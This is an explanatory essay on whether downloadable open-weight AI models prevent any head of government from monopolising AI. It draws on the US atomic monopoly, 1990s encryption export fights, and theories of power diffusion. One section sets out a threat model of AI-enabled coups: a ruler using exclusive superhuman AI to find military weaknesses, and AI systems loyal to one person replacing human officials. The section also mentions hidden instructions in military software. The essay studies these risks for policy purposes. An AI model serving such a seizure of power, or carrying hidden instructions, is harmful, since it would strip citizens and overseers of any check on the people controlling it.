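# Open-weight AI models as a limit on executive control of AI

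## What the claim says and what would make it true

An open-weight AI model is one that anyone can download, run and modify. Developers in China, the United States and elsewhere have published many such models, and copies are stored on private machines around the world. The claim is that, because of these copies, no president or head of government can now have the sole control over AI that the United States government sought over the atomic bomb in the late 1940s, when it tried to control the weapons, the materials and the knowledge behind them.

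People in Washington already often compare AI to nuclear weapons. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) lists examples, including a 2024 recommendation to Congress for a crash programme modelled on the wartime project that built the bomb, and an energy secretary who called the AI race "Manhattan Project 2". Gibbons thinks the analogy often misleads, and quotes two experts who see "no comparable analog" in the nuclear field to the public release of a capability that anyone can use and improve. The claim that open-weight models limit executive control of AI depends on this difference between AI and nuclear weapons.

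### Files and services

A model's weights are the numbers it learns in training. To answer a question, a computer turns the text into numbers, combines them with the weights through many layers of multiplication and addition, and calculates a probability for each possible next piece of text. Training is the expensive part. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence prepared with help from more than 100 experts, puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. The finished weights are stored as a set of files. A model with 100 billion weights, at two bytes each, takes up about 200 gigabytes, which fits on an ordinary hard drive.

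The weight files and the published architecture (the plan for how the weights combine) are enough to run the model. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) gives a stricter list for an open-weight release: the complete weights, the tokenizer that cuts text into units, a full account of the architecture, and enough code to run the model on any input. "Open-weight" is a weaker term than "open-source". *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) explains that many developers publish the weights but keep back the training data or code, so a downloader cannot rebuild the model from scratch. This matters less for control than it might seem, because anyone with the weights can still run the model and fine-tune it (train it further on new data to change how it behaves).

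A hosted model stays on the servers of its developer or a cloud company, and customers send it requests over the internet. Brookings, a Washington think tank, says providers of closed models "retain full control" over how customers use them. Providers can turn a customer away, keep records of requests, change the model overnight or switch it off. Anthropic switched off two of its models in June 2026 after a government order, according to its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). Some customers also use open-weight models through a cloud company that runs the files for them. These customers hold no copy and can lose access too.

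Inference compute is the chips and power needed to run a trained model, as opposed to training it. Copying a 200-gigabyte model costs almost nothing, but serving thousands of people from the copy takes specialised chips, which somebody has to own. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in July 2026 that open models without dangerous capabilities cost nothing "besides the compute needed to run them", but that compute is a large expense for anyone who wants to use them in quantity.

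The frontier consists of the most capable models that exist at a given date. The public frontier consists of the most capable models that developers have released, as downloads or hosted services, so it can be well behind the models that a laboratory or an army keeps private. The lag is the time between a capability's first appearance in a closed model and its first appearance in an open-weight one. Developers can shorten the lag by distillation, which is training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model.

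### Two kinds of monopoly and three powers

The executive is the head of government and the agencies that answer to that person, as distinct from the legislature and the courts. A state has an external monopoly on a technology when no other state has it. An executive has a domestic monopoly when it alone decides who in its country may hold or use the technology.

An external monopoly and a domestic one can exist without each other. A country whose private firms made the world's only advanced models, and sold them freely at home, would have only the external monopoly. A government that banned private AI while rival states ran their own would have only the domestic one. The United States is in a similar position to the second case with nuclear weapons. The president still has sole authority to order a launch, as Gibbons describes, although several other countries have long had the bomb.

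Ackerman (2026), in *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies*, argues that AI, which he classes as a weapon of mass destruction, should not stay in the hands of oligarchs. Public ownership would put the companies that make the strongest American models under state control. It would not by itself create a domestic monopoly, since a legislature could set the terms and private citizens could still use models from elsewhere.

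Open weights affect an external monopoly through what other states can run, and a domestic one through what companies, universities, newspapers and private citizens inside the country can run without asking permission.

An executive might also want any of three different powers, and the word "control" tends to blur them.

An executive might want to be the only holder of AI models at a given level of capability. This is its easiest aim to defeat, because publishing the weights of a single model at that level ends the exclusivity.

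A government might want to decide who else may use AI. It can hold this power even when thousands of firms have AI, as long as their access depends on the government's permission. One American instrument is the is-informed letter, a notice by which the Commerce Department immediately imposes an export licence requirement on a single company.

Or it might want a decisive lead, meaning AI so much better than anyone else's that the others' models would be little use against it. An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point considers an extreme case, in which superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) could override an enemy's cyber defences and disable its command and control. Others could then have plenty of AI and still lose. Amodei mainly fears a lead of this kind, in which an authoritarian government builds stronger models than the United States has. He considers it "irrelevant"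 whether that government publishes them. He suggests that the most dangerous model may be one that a developer trains in secret and gives only to China's army and security ministry.

### The argument in five premises

Stated in full, the argument runs as follows.

1. Nobody can recall weights once a developer has released them.
2. Someone outside any one executive's reach will keep releasing them.
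3. Released models are close enough to the frontier to matter.
4. Those who download the models can run them at a useful scale.
5. Capability in other hands restrains an executive.

Therefore no executive can monopolise AI.

The importance of each premise depends on which power is at stake. Premises 1 and 2 are nearly enough to rule out an executive having sole possession of AI at the level the released models have reached. They are much less effective at ruling out executive control over who may use it. A company that has the files but rents its chips from a cloud provider still depends on a firm that the government can instruct, so the argument against this kind of control rests mainly on premise 4. Premise 3 matters most for ruling out a decisive lead. Every version needs premise 5, because without it the argument shows only that many people have a technology, not what an executive can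 do to them.

Premise 2 also refers to "any one executive", but it could hold for some executives and not others. A developer in Beijing is largely outside Washington's reach but well within the Chinese leadership's. The general conclusion therefore requires releases from more than one jurisdiction, or from people whom no government can find.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Premise 1 is the easiest to establish. A developer uploads the model's files to a site such as Hugging Face, the main public library of models, and other people download them. Each download is a complete working copy that can run on a machine with no connection to the developer, so no one can disable it by closing the user's account or shutting down the developer's servers.

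Bengio and colleagues conclude that there is no way to roll back all existing copies of an open-weight model. They acknowledge that removing a model from hosting sites makes it harder to find, which is a significant barrier for many casual users with bad intentions. But a determined person can still get the model if anyone has stored a copy or posted one elsewhere, and for a popular model somebody almost certainly has. Existing copies also make flaws harder to fix. The developer of an open-weight model can only publish a new version and hope that people adopt it, whereas the host of a closed model can correct a flaw for every user at once.

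Developers often release model weights under a licence, but its terms cannot bring the files back. Özcan and colleagues also doubt that developers can enforce these licences reliably. They cite the alleged use of Meta's models for Chinese military purposes, which Meta's licence forbade.

According to a 2024 article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, nuclear reactors, fuel and centrifuges are relatively easy to notice when they cross a border, but very little can stop a model from spreading after an open release.

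People who agree on little else about open models agree that a developer cannot take back released weights. Amodei, whose company keeps its models closed, writes that they "cannot be withdrawn". Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter in favour of open weights, accepts that released weights are "beyond the original developer's control" and that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. This admission is awkward for the letter's signatories, which makes it better evidence. China's *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) calls releases "one-directional" because a developer can open a closed model later but cannot close an open one. Z.AI, a Chinese company that develops large models, co-wrote it.

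So premise 1 is true, but narrower than it sounds. Nobody can erase every copy, but a government can still punish people for keeping or using them. That threat would weigh most on those with the most to lose, such as banks, hospitals and listed companies. Amodei objects to a ban on American businesses using Chinese open models partly because criminals would ignore it. If he is right, such a ban would be a poor defence against criminals but could still be quite effective at controlling law-abiding firms.

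An open-weight model that can't be recalled can still become outdated. People can fine-tune it and write better software around it, but the released weights don't change, while developers go on training stronger models. Irreversible release sets a minimum level of capability that the public can have, and whether that minimum rises depends on further releases.

### Evidence for the other premises

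Premise 2 is therefore a forecast of how developers and governments will behave. Past releases support it only in part, because a company that published its last model can withhold the next. Better evidence would show why developers publish, which governments have authority over them, and what those governments have done when they disliked a release. Axios reported in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) that the Trump administration had weighed action against open models, including sanctions on Chinese laboratories that it accused of stealing American research through distillation. Theft could in principle supply weights that no developer chose to publish, though Bengio and colleagues knew of no confirmed public case as of December 2025.

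Premise 3 can be tested by repeatedly running the same tests on open and closed models and measuring the lag in months. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues estimated that the leading closed models were less than a year ahead on prominent benchmarks. Axios reported that by July the Chinese open-weight model Kimi K3 was approaching the performance of frontier American models. These comparisons include only models that outsiders can test, so they would miss one that a state keeps secret. What counts as "close enough to matter" also depends on the task. A newspaper can search leaked documents with a year-old model, but a lag of even a few months could be too long for a ministry defending its network against an attacker with the latest model.

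The evidence on premise 4 is about how much memory a model needs, what each task costs, who owns the chips, and whether those owners would keep serving customers whom a government disliked. Tse and colleagues say that the largest open-weight models take substantial compute and technical expertise to serve and fine-tune. They mean this as partial reassurance about misuse, since it keeps the most capable models away from poorly equipped criminals, but it also keeps them away from poorly equipped citizens. The chips are also a possible point of control. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) treats the concentration of chip manufacturing as inevitable and proposes using it as a checkpoint for verifying compliance, under multilateral institutions so that no single government has sole authority over enforcement. An executive that controlled such a checkpoint alone would regain much of the power it had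 lost when the weights were released.

The evidence on premise 5 has to come from history, from theories of how technology and power spread, and from cases in which people used open models against a government's wishes, or tried to. No benchmark can settle the premise. Journal of Democracy's *Why Open-Weight AI Models Are Critical for Freedom*, a November 2026 essay by Alex Gladstein, who works with the Human Rights Foundation, argues for it. Gladstein has helped train activists to use AI, and argues that a dissident can safely plan a protest only with a model on her own machine, because the company behind a hosted model can read her requests and governments can demand them. He acknowledges that models small enough for a phone are too weak to run the personal agents that activists need. His examples, which include apps for the families of jailed dissidents and tools for organising protests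 more securely, show that open models are useful to a government's opponents, but not whether they change how the government behaves, which is a harder question.

Governments can download open-weight models too. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that the American government can run OpenAI's open-weight models on classified machines cut off from the internet, with no relationship to OpenAI and "no usage policy to negotiate". A supplier of hosted models can refuse a ministry or write conditions into its contract. No supplier can do either to a ministry that runs its own copy on its own chips, and the ministry probably has far more chips than a dissident does. Evidence for premise 5 therefore has to cover what both governments and their critics do with open models.

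## The historical record: atomic weapons and encryption

In the 1940s, the United States tried to control atomic weapons as knowledge of them spread. In the 1990s, it tried to do the same with encryption software, which scrambles messages so that only the intended recipient can read them. It lost exclusive possession both times, but the bomb spread to other governments, while encryption spread to companies and private citizens. This difference greatly affected what presidents could control at home.

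### How the atomic monopoly worked

President Harry Truman took personal control of the atomic bomb before Congress had passed any law about it. *Eric Ross on Alex Wellerstein's The Most Awful Responsibility* (Ross, 2026) reviews a book in which the historian Alex Wellerstein argues that the bomb project largely ran itself when Truman inherited it, and that the attack on Nagasaki in August 1945 seems to have surprised him. The day after the attack, Truman ordered a halt and reserved for himself the decision to drop any more bombs.

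A year later, Congress dealt with ownership in the *Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, which put the technology under a civilian Atomic Energy Commission. The president appointed its five members and the Senate confirmed them. The Commission owned all fissionable material in the country (the plutonium and enriched uranium that can sustain an explosive chain reaction) and nearly every plant that could make it. It could give material to researchers and hospitals, but never enough for a bomb, and had to take it back from anyone who misused it. People needed a licence to transfer even raw uranium once it was mined, unless the quantity was trivial.

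The rules on weapons gave the president more direct power. The Commission could build bombs only with his express consent, which it had to obtain at least once a year. He also decided how much fissionable material it would produce, and he could order it to hand weapons to the armed forces.

Congress also tried to control knowledge, through a category called "restricted data". This covered all data on making or using atomic weapons, producing fissionable material, or using that material for power, except what the Commission judged safe to publish. Anyone who disclosed restricted data in order to injure the United States could face life imprisonment or death. Inventors could no longer patent devices that were useful only for making atomic weapons or fissionable material, and had to report them to the Commission.

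This was close to a domestic monopoly, but Congress kept some control. For example, the Commission could not license a civilian use of atomic energy until Congress had had 90 days to consider it. *US Atomic Energy Act of 1946*, an entry on the website The President and the Bomb, notes that the Act also contains nothing about who may order the use of a bomb. Truman's authority over use rested on practice. It helped that the Commission, not the military, had physical custody of almost all the weapons. Wellerstein writes in *What You May Not Know About Truman* that when the generals pressed for access in July 1948, Truman told them that the bomb "isn't a military weapon". Wellerstein thinks that Truman kept the bomb to himself mainly to stop anyone from using it again.

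### Allies, ore and a bad forecast

To remain the only country with the bomb, the United States also had to withhold information from its allies and uranium from its rivals. British and Canadian scientists had worked on the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the first bombs. The 1946 Act ended this partnership by banning exchanges with other nations about industrial uses of atomic energy until Congress declared that effective international safeguards existed. Its penalties for disclosing restricted data made no exception for allies. Congress relaxed the rule in October 1951 with *Public Law 235* (1951), which allowed some restricted data to go to other countries if the president approved. Britain tested its own bomb a year later.

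General Leslie Groves, who had run the Manhattan Project, also tried to corner the market in uranium ore through a joint body with the British, which the Nuclear Museum describes in *Combined Development Trust* (2014). In a secret letter of December 1945, *The Chairman of the Combined Development Trust (Groves)*, he reported that the Trust's member nations controlled 97% of uranium output from the countries then producing it. But they controlled only 35% of the large low-grade deposits that countries might develop in ten years or more if they ignored the cost, and Russia and Argentina had the rest. Groves concluded that there was "no possibility" of complete control.

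He knew that full control would require far more than buying ore. Time reported in *The Atomic Age* that he told a Senate committee the world would need inspectors who could enter "every man's house" and "nose into everyone's business".

Groves's forecasts of when the Soviet Union would have a bomb were poor. The historian Michael Gordin, in *How Long Until Armageddon?*, found three different estimates from the autumn of 1945. In September Groves told the War Department that the Soviets would need up to ten years. In October he told the House of Representatives that another country would need five to 20 years. In November he told the Senate that the Soviets would need 15 to 20 years if they worked in complete secrecy, "more likely the latter". According to War on the Rocks, a military affairs website, he wrote in a magazine in 1948 that the Soviets could not have built a bomb within a decade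 even with the Manhattan Project's complete blueprints.

The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Hiroshima. American intelligence had expected a Soviet bomb between 1950 and 1953, and the physicists Hans Bethe and Frederick Seitz had predicted one in about 1951. Gordin notes that people with the most access to secrets tended to make the longest estimates. Groves knew about the hold on uranium and understood better than anyone how hard it was to build the factories. He was right that both would slow the Soviets down, but he had not allowed for Stalin, who could force an impoverished country to put the bomb first, strip factories from Central and Eastern Europe, and send prospectors across Central Asia. Groves also seems to have left Soviet espionage out of his estimates, though spies inside the Manhattan Project had obtained a good deal of information about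 how the Americans built the bomb.

So the controls probably delayed the Soviet bomb, but by much less than their designer expected. Britain tested its own bomb in October 1952, despite losing access to American information.

### The domestic monopoly survived

By the end of 1952 three countries had the bomb, but within the United States the government still had a monopoly. No American company, university or citizen was any closer to having a bomb than in 1946. At least one witness before Congress had treated domestic and international control as separate questions from the start. In testimony published by the National Security Archive, a research institute in Washington, the witness argued that domestic control was necessary "no matter what international policy" the country eventually adopted.

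The loss of the US monopoly on atomic weapons did loosen some controls at home. According to *Atomic Energy Acts*, an encyclopedia entry, extreme secrecy had lost much of its purpose by 1954 because the Soviet Union already had the technology and the United States needed allies more than secrets. That year Congress passed a new Atomic Energy Act, which allowed private companies to own nuclear reactors under licence. Business pressure mattered as well, since many Republicans had always favoured private ownership. But Congress left the rules on making and holding weapons largely unchanged.

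The Soviet Union, Britain, France and China each built the bomb as a state project, and each government kept it. One reason is that making a bomb took a national industry. A government that could commandeer factories, scientists and mines had a chance of building one, while a private group had almost no chance. In 1963 President Kennedy warned of a world with 15 or 20 nuclear powers by the 1970s. He considered that prospect extremely dangerous, but even then only governments would have had the bomb.

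### Whether the Soviet test made the president stronger

A rival's bomb made it riskier for an American president to make nuclear threats abroad, but it does not appear to have limited his power at home. It also gave him reasons to build more weapons.

The first of these was the hydrogen bomb, a far more powerful design that uses a fission explosion to set off fusion. History Today's *The Development of the Hydrogen Bomb* suggests that Truman first heard of it in October 1949, weeks after he learned of the Soviet test. Part of Congress wanted him to move faster. Senator Brien McMahon, who chaired the congressional committee on atomic energy, pressed him for a crash programme, and Truman complained that the military was "blitzing" him into it. A memorandum to Truman in the State Department's *Foreign Relations of the United States, 1949* urged him to decide early because the committee was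 preparing to act.

Truman ordered the work to go ahead on 31 January 1950. In his letter to the Commission's chairman, he left its scale and pace to the Commission and the Defense Department (Nonpro Archive, 2023). In a public statement, he described the decision as part of his "responsibility as Commander in Chief" (Nuclear Museum). He needed no new legal authority to respond to the Soviet test with a much larger weapon, because the 1946 Act already let him direct the production of weapons.

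On the same day, Truman ordered a review of national security policy, which produced a report known as NSC-68. Its main author, the State Department official Paul Nitze, wanted a large military build-up. The report was "quite different from what Truman expected", according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *NSC-68 and the Dawn of the Cold War*, and he did not adopt it when he received it in April. *NSC-68*, a chapter in the book *America's Cold Warrior*, explains that he signed it only after the Korean War broke out in June. Military spending requests then rose from less than $13 billion in the spring of 1950 to more than $60 billion in 1951, according to Teaching American History's *NSC 68, United States Objectives and Programs for National Security*. Truman also declared a national emergency in December 1950. The Soviet test helped to start the review, but without the Korean War Truman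 might not have adopted the report.

The war also weakened one of Truman's own controls, civilian custody of atomic weapons. He transferred a small number of them to the military. Wellerstein interprets this as part of an unspoken bargain for the military's support when Truman dismissed General Douglas MacArthur. Truman kept the sole authority to order the weapons' use. From the Eisenhower administration onwards the military held nearly the whole stockpile, but still could not use the weapons without the president's authority.

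The historian Garry Wills argues much more broadly in *Bomb Power* that modern presidential power grew out of the Manhattan Project, which the president had funded and run in secret. The Federation of American Scientists' 2010 review, also titled *Bomb Power*, objects that Wills never settles whether the bomb was a model for later presidents, the origin of their powers or the force behind them. It also points out mistakes, such as dating to 1947 a legal definition of covert action that Congress enacted in 1991. I would not rely much on the strong version of his thesis.

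Even in the weak version, though, presidential power grew during the years of secrecy and American monopoly on the bomb. The Soviet test did not reverse that growth.

In 1950 the editors of The Nation opposed the hydrogen bomb because they thought protecting it would require a vast security apparatus and repressive measures, as the magazine later recalled in *President Truman Announces the US Will Seek to Develop a Hydrogen Bomb*. The atomic record is discouraging for premise 5, the claim that capability in other hands restrains an executive, because a foreign rival's capability gave the president an argument for more weapons, money and secrecy.

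### Designs without plutonium

Knowledge of how to build an atomic bomb spread much more easily than the bomb itself. In 1964 the Livermore weapons laboratory in California hired young physicists with no weapons experience to find out whether they could design a bomb from public sources. The National Security Archive (2025) has published the declassified records of this project, the Nth Country Experiment. David Dobson and David Pipkorn began the work, and Robert Selden joined in 1965. They could use unclassified publications and the laboratory's computers, but could communicate with their supervisors only in writing, so that the supervisors' facial expressions would not give them hints.

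They chose a plutonium implosion bomb, the harder of the two wartime designs, partly because it was a more interesting problem. By the end of 1966, after about three person-years of work, they had a final design. A weapons designer at the laboratory later told them that it would have made "a pretty impressive bang", of the same order as the Hiroshima explosion. The device would have been too big for a missile but small enough to carry in an aeroplane or a truck.

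The records also include an estimate of what it would cost a country to build such weapons. Producing fifty kilograms of plutonium would require a reactor of 200 megawatts and processing plants, at about $60 million, plus about $10 million a year for fuel and several hundred staff. Plutonium was the major expense, and design was cheap by comparison. However, the physicists were unusually able, and nobody built their device, so the experiment doesn't show how hard it would have been to build.

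A court case in 1979 tested whether the government could still keep such knowledge secret. The Progressive, a political magazine, planned to publish an article by Howard Morland on how the hydrogen bomb works. Morland said he had used only unclassified sources. The government replied that this made no difference, because information could be restricted data from the moment someone wrote it down, even if nobody had leaked it from a government file. Goodale (1979) examined this theory in *'Born Classified'*.

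In *United States v. Progressive, Inc.*, Judge Robert Warren (1979) temporarily banned publication of an article about the hydrogen bomb. He accepted that nobody "build[s] a hydrogen bomb in the basement", since building one takes a large, sophisticated industry and skilled scientists. But he thought the article could help a medium-sized country avoid dead ends and build a bomb sooner.

The ban failed within months. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Progressive Inc. (W.D. Wis.)*, government physicists wrote a letter to a senator listing published sources for the secret, and seven newspapers printed it even though the Department of Energy had classified it. The government gave up after another newspaper printed a letter by Charles Hansen, a private citizen, that also revealed the secret. The Progressive published the article in November 1979. Publication did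 not weaken the government's monopoly on the weapons, because readers still had no plutonium.

### How encryption escaped

Unlike atomic weapons, encryption doesn't require a scarce material such as plutonium. Once someone has written a good encryption program, anyone with an ordinary computer can copy and run it. American officials worried that foreign armies, terrorists and drug smugglers would use such programs to hide their messages from American intelligence, so the government classed encryption software as a munition and required a licence to export it.

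In 1991 the programmer Philip Zimmermann released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. Copies spread over the internet to other countries. Federal prosecutors investigated him for it, then dropped the case in early 1996 without charging him. A conviction would have frightened other programmers, but it would not have removed the copies already in circulation.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, challenged the rules in court in 1995. He had written an encryption program called Snuffle, whose source code (the human-readable text of a program) filled fewer than four printed pages. The State Department told him he needed a licence to export not only the code but also a set of instructions in English and his academic paper, although it later dropped the requirement for the paper.

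Judge Betty Fletcher (1999), writing for the majority in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, described how export controls on encryption worked after President Clinton moved them to the Commerce Department in 1996. Posting code on a website counted as an export if people abroad could reach it, but printing the same code in a book generally did not. Other software was exempt if it was already public or sold by foreigners, but encryption was not, so an American could need permission to publish something that foreigners already had. Officials could refuse a licence on broad grounds of national security or foreign policy. There was no time limit once an application reached the president, and no court could review the final decision.

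Fletcher's court ruled two to one that these rules violated the First Amendment because they let officials block scientific expression in advance with almost no limits on their discretion. The dissenting judge thought encryption code was mainly a tool and that exporting it was closer to conduct than to speech.

The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* records that the appeals court withdrew its opinion in Bernstein's favor and agreed to rehear the case. Before it could, the government loosened its rules on open-source encryption in 2000. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict, but in 2003 a judge found that he had no standing to sue.

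The courts therefore never forced the government to abandon its controls, although the threat of losing must have made compromise more attractive. Companies also wanted strong encryption for online payments, and foreign programmers could write it too. It is hard to say how much each of these pressures contributed. Because the software could be copied, a stricter rule could inconvenience American publishers without taking the software away from anyone who had it.

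Governments looked for other ways to read messages. Congress had already passed the Communications Assistance for Law Enforcement Act in 1994, which required telephone companies to make their networks suitable for lawful wiretaps. Britain's Regulation of Investigatory Powers Act, passed in 2000, let the authorities demand encryption keys and made refusal punishable by prison. In 2013, documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the National Security Agency was collecting data from large American internet companies and had worked to weaken encryption. Many people had entrusted their messages to companies that could read them, so a government could often go to the company instead of breaking the encryption. People who encrypted messages on their own machines were better protected, but some countries could still order them to hand over their keys.

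### Where open weights fit

Like encryption software, open weights spread as finished copies that cross borders easily. Publishing them is a much bigger step than publishing a bomb design; the nuclear equivalent would be plutonium that anyone could duplicate. A country with the Livermore physicists' design would still have to build a reactor, whereas a person who downloads a model gets the result of its training for free.

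In other respects open weights are closer to the bomb. Few organisations can train a new frontier model, so governments have only a few to pressure. Chips are today's scarce material, but private firms own and trade them, whereas the Atomic Energy Commission owned all the plutonium in the country. A government that wanted the same control over chips would have to take over an existing commercial market. Groves's experience with uranium also suggests caution, since controlling 97% of then-current output gained less time than he expected.

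The encryption precedent applies less well when an executive wants a decisive lead in AI. A cipher that nobody can break protects its user even if the government has a better one, but a copy of an old AI model does not protect its user against a much stronger model.

*Bernstein* also offers developers little legal protection. Fletcher's reasoning depended on people reading source code and using it to exchange ideas, and she expressly left open the status of object code, the machine-readable form of a program. Nobody reads weights as text, so they seem more like object code. A developer could argue that publishing weights is a way of sharing scientific results, but would be relying on an opinion that the court withdrew.

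Open-weight models differ most from atomic weapons and encryption in who receives them. The bomb went to governments, and strong encryption mattered most to people who had lacked it. Open weights go to foreign ministries, companies, criminals and dissidents at the same time. A president could therefore cite a rival's models as a reason for more power, as Truman's advisers did with the Soviet bomb, while governing citizens who already have copies of those models.

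## Theories of whether spreading a technology spreads power

Premise 5 is that capability in other hands restrains an executive. The Soviet bomb is a poor test of this, because Truman's domestic critics had no bomb, whereas a newspaper or an opposition party can download an AI model. Some theorists think wide access lets people keep the powerful in check. Sceptics reply that the leaders will stay ahead anyway, or that dangerous technology in many hands will make the public want a stronger state.

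### Exclusive access and coups

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the most direct account of how wide access to AI could restrain a ruler. It considers future AI that surpasses top human experts at weapons design, strategy, persuasion and hacking. A head of state who alone had such AI could use it to find weaknesses in military computers, or to develop weapons without engineers who might expose the project. The report argues that if everyone had the same AI, a small group would still find it hard to take over a country, because "different actors could keep each other in check".

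The claim is that rivals with access to AI could check an executive's use of it. An opposition party's lawyers could use AI to find the same loophole as the president's lawyers and close it. An outside auditor could use AI to look for hidden instructions in military software. The check would have to be fairly dependable, since coups don't always need much force. Sixty soldiers deposed the president of Dahomey in 1967, and ten carried out the 1981 coup in Ghana. Stopping a coup depends on whether everyone else can see what is happening and respond in time.

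The report supports only partial open release, although it says that making every capability public would do the most to prevent exclusive access. It recommends keeping military research capabilities from the public and having several government bodies oversee them. Hacking capabilities should go first to people who secure critical systems, and AI research capabilities to employees and auditors. The report recommends sharing strategic and political skills with the public wherever possible. Where that is too dangerous, it recommends giving the legislature, all the main parties, auditors and others the same access as the head of state.

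None of the report's proposals requires anyone to publish weights, and a hosted model that anyone could use would satisfy most of them. But a hosted model is easier to shut off than downloaded copies, and a leader planning a coup would have good reason to shut it off first. Downloaded copies would still work after that, so open weights offer some protection that the proposals lack.

Distributing copies of a model gives only limited protection. Forethought warns that the danger remains if many people can use a model but only a few have enough inference compute to get the best results from it. Copies also would not stop a ruler from replacing soldiers and officials with AI systems loyal to one person, another danger the report describes. Even dictators now depend on people who can refuse an order, leak it or carry it out slowly. If AI systems did that work, giving citizens good models on their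 laptops would not restore this check. Cheap AI labour would also let a government use legal powers that it never had the staff to exercise, for example by enforcing minor laws selectively against its opponents.

### Full models and restricted services

Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher, takes a similar view of exclusive access in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). He was responding to proposals that governments should license the most advanced models for safety reasons. He thought that licences would create the concentration of power that people ought to fear.

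Howard's argument starts from the fact that these models are general-purpose. A developer cannot guarantee that nobody will misuse one, any more than a computer manufacturer can guarantee that nobody will type a blackmail letter. The developer could guarantee this only by keeping the model from the public and offering a narrow service instead. But people with the full model can fine-tune it, study it and use it to build the next one, so they pull further ahead of people who have only the service. Those left out then have a strong incentive to steal the weights, bribe someone for them, or spend the roughly $100 million that he thought a leading model cost to train. Big companies, governments and organised criminals would end up with full models, and law-abiding citizens would not.

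Howard worried mostly about companies, but his argument applies at least as well to an executive, because someone has to run the licensing scheme. He called the licensing board "potentially the most powerful group in the world". A president who could appoint and dismiss its members would have something close to a domestic monopoly, even without owning any models.

His alternative is to give everyone full access and rely on most people being decent. Some people would misuse it, but far more would use the same tools to look for threats. This has worked reasonably well for open-source software, where a stranger can find a flaw and everyone can install the fix. It is less convincing for biology, because a million well-meaning people with good models might not be able to undo the release of one engineered virus.

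Howard proposes protecting the equipment an attacker would need, such as laboratories and machines that print DNA, and he is right that this is less intrusive than policing every computer. But it takes time, and he thought there was plenty, citing a forecast that put the chance of transformative artificial general intelligence by 2043 below 1%. That forecast now looks very hard to defend.

In June 2026, Howard still wanted to open up and democratise AI that improves itself (Willison, 2026). He added that a leading laboratory that favours slowing down should stop using its own best model for frontier research, because otherwise its advantage over everyone else will grow. Publishing older weights would not remove that advantage, because it comes from models the laboratory uses before releasing them.

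### Whether defence is easy

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, shares Howard's distrust of central control but does not think that spreading a technology is enough. *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) argues for speeding up technologies that protect people more than they help attackers and that do not depend on a central authority. Its examples include air filtering, pocket devices that detect a new virus, and open instructions for making vaccines.

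The political part of his argument is that liberal societies survive best when defence is easy. When attack is easier, he expects a period of "war of all against all" and then rule by the strongest. Simply giving everyone powerful tools could therefore backfire, because in a world that favours attackers, someone can always offer to protect the public and then refuse to give up power.

This condition is important for premise 5 because copies of a model restrain an executive if people can use them to protect themselves, but may strengthen the executive if people mainly use them to hurt each other. Buterin has kept to the general approach. According to CoinMarketCap's *Vitalik Buterin Calls for Decentralization To Prevent Power Concentration*, he published another essay in December 2025 that recommends spreading technology as a remedy for concentrated power in government, business and social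 movements.

Unlike an air filter, an AI model that finds security flaws for a hospital can find the same flaws for a thief. Whoever has the best model can find them first. That would help the defence if that person were public-spirited, but it would also make the public depend on the strongest party, who would be much like the protector Buterin warns about. Open weights would help more if flaws stayed fixed once found, because a hospital that has installed a repair no longer needs the protector's goodwill for that flaw.

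Buterin also accepts one form of central control. If AI became an immediate danger, he would want the ability to cut the world's available compute by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless three international bodies each signed a permit every week. A permit would cover every chip or none, so nobody could use it to switch off a single company or country. A president with a national licensing office would have that selective power. Buterin expects any safety law to exempt the government's military by default, which would mean it restricted citizens' AI but not the executive's.

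### The access effect and the performance effect

The theories so far treat access as something people either have or lack. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, look at how it changes as AI gets cheaper. They define compute efficiency as a function that converts money spent on training into performance:

*p* = *f*ₜ(*i*)

Here *i* is the investment in dollars, *p* is the performance of the resulting model, and *f*ₜ is the efficiency at time *t*. Efficiency rises when chips do more calculations per dollar and when better algorithms need fewer calculations. So the same investment buys more each year:

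*f*ₜ₊₁(*i*) > *f*ₜ(*i*)

This has two effects. The access effect is that any given level of performance takes less investment, so more people can afford it. Training a program to classify images with 93% accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The performance effect is that everyone, including whoever was already ahead, can get a better model for the same budget.

Pilz and colleagues illustrate this with an unnamed "Capability X" and three kinds of developer. At first nobody can train a model that has it. As efficiency improves, the largest investor becomes able to, then a medium-sized company, and eventually an individual. By then the largest investor has moved on to capabilities that the other two lack, so the three still rank in the same order even though access to Capability X is much wider.

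In practice the leader may do better than this, because the simple version of the model holds everyone's spending constant. AI companies' investment in compute rose thirtyfold between 2013 and 2021, mostly at the largest companies. Leading developers have also become more secretive. OpenAI published GPT-2's architecture, data and methods in 2019 but disclosed almost none of this for GPT-4 in 2023, so others could not easily copy the improvements. Windows on Theory's *All Watched Over* (2026) contrasts the 1970s, when computers were becoming smaller and more widely distributed, with the present, when the most capable AI is going into ever larger data centres. This trend is compatible with the access effect, because the cost of last year's capability can fall while the cost of being first rises.

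The model also assumes at first that people can use only AI they train themselves, which is not true when weights are open. A single release can give an individual in Nairobi or Warsaw a model that only a rich company could afford to train, years before the access effect would have. Pilz and colleagues acknowledge this but warn that releasing weights gives up all control over misuse. But the performance effect continues. Companies and governments can still keep stronger models than those released.

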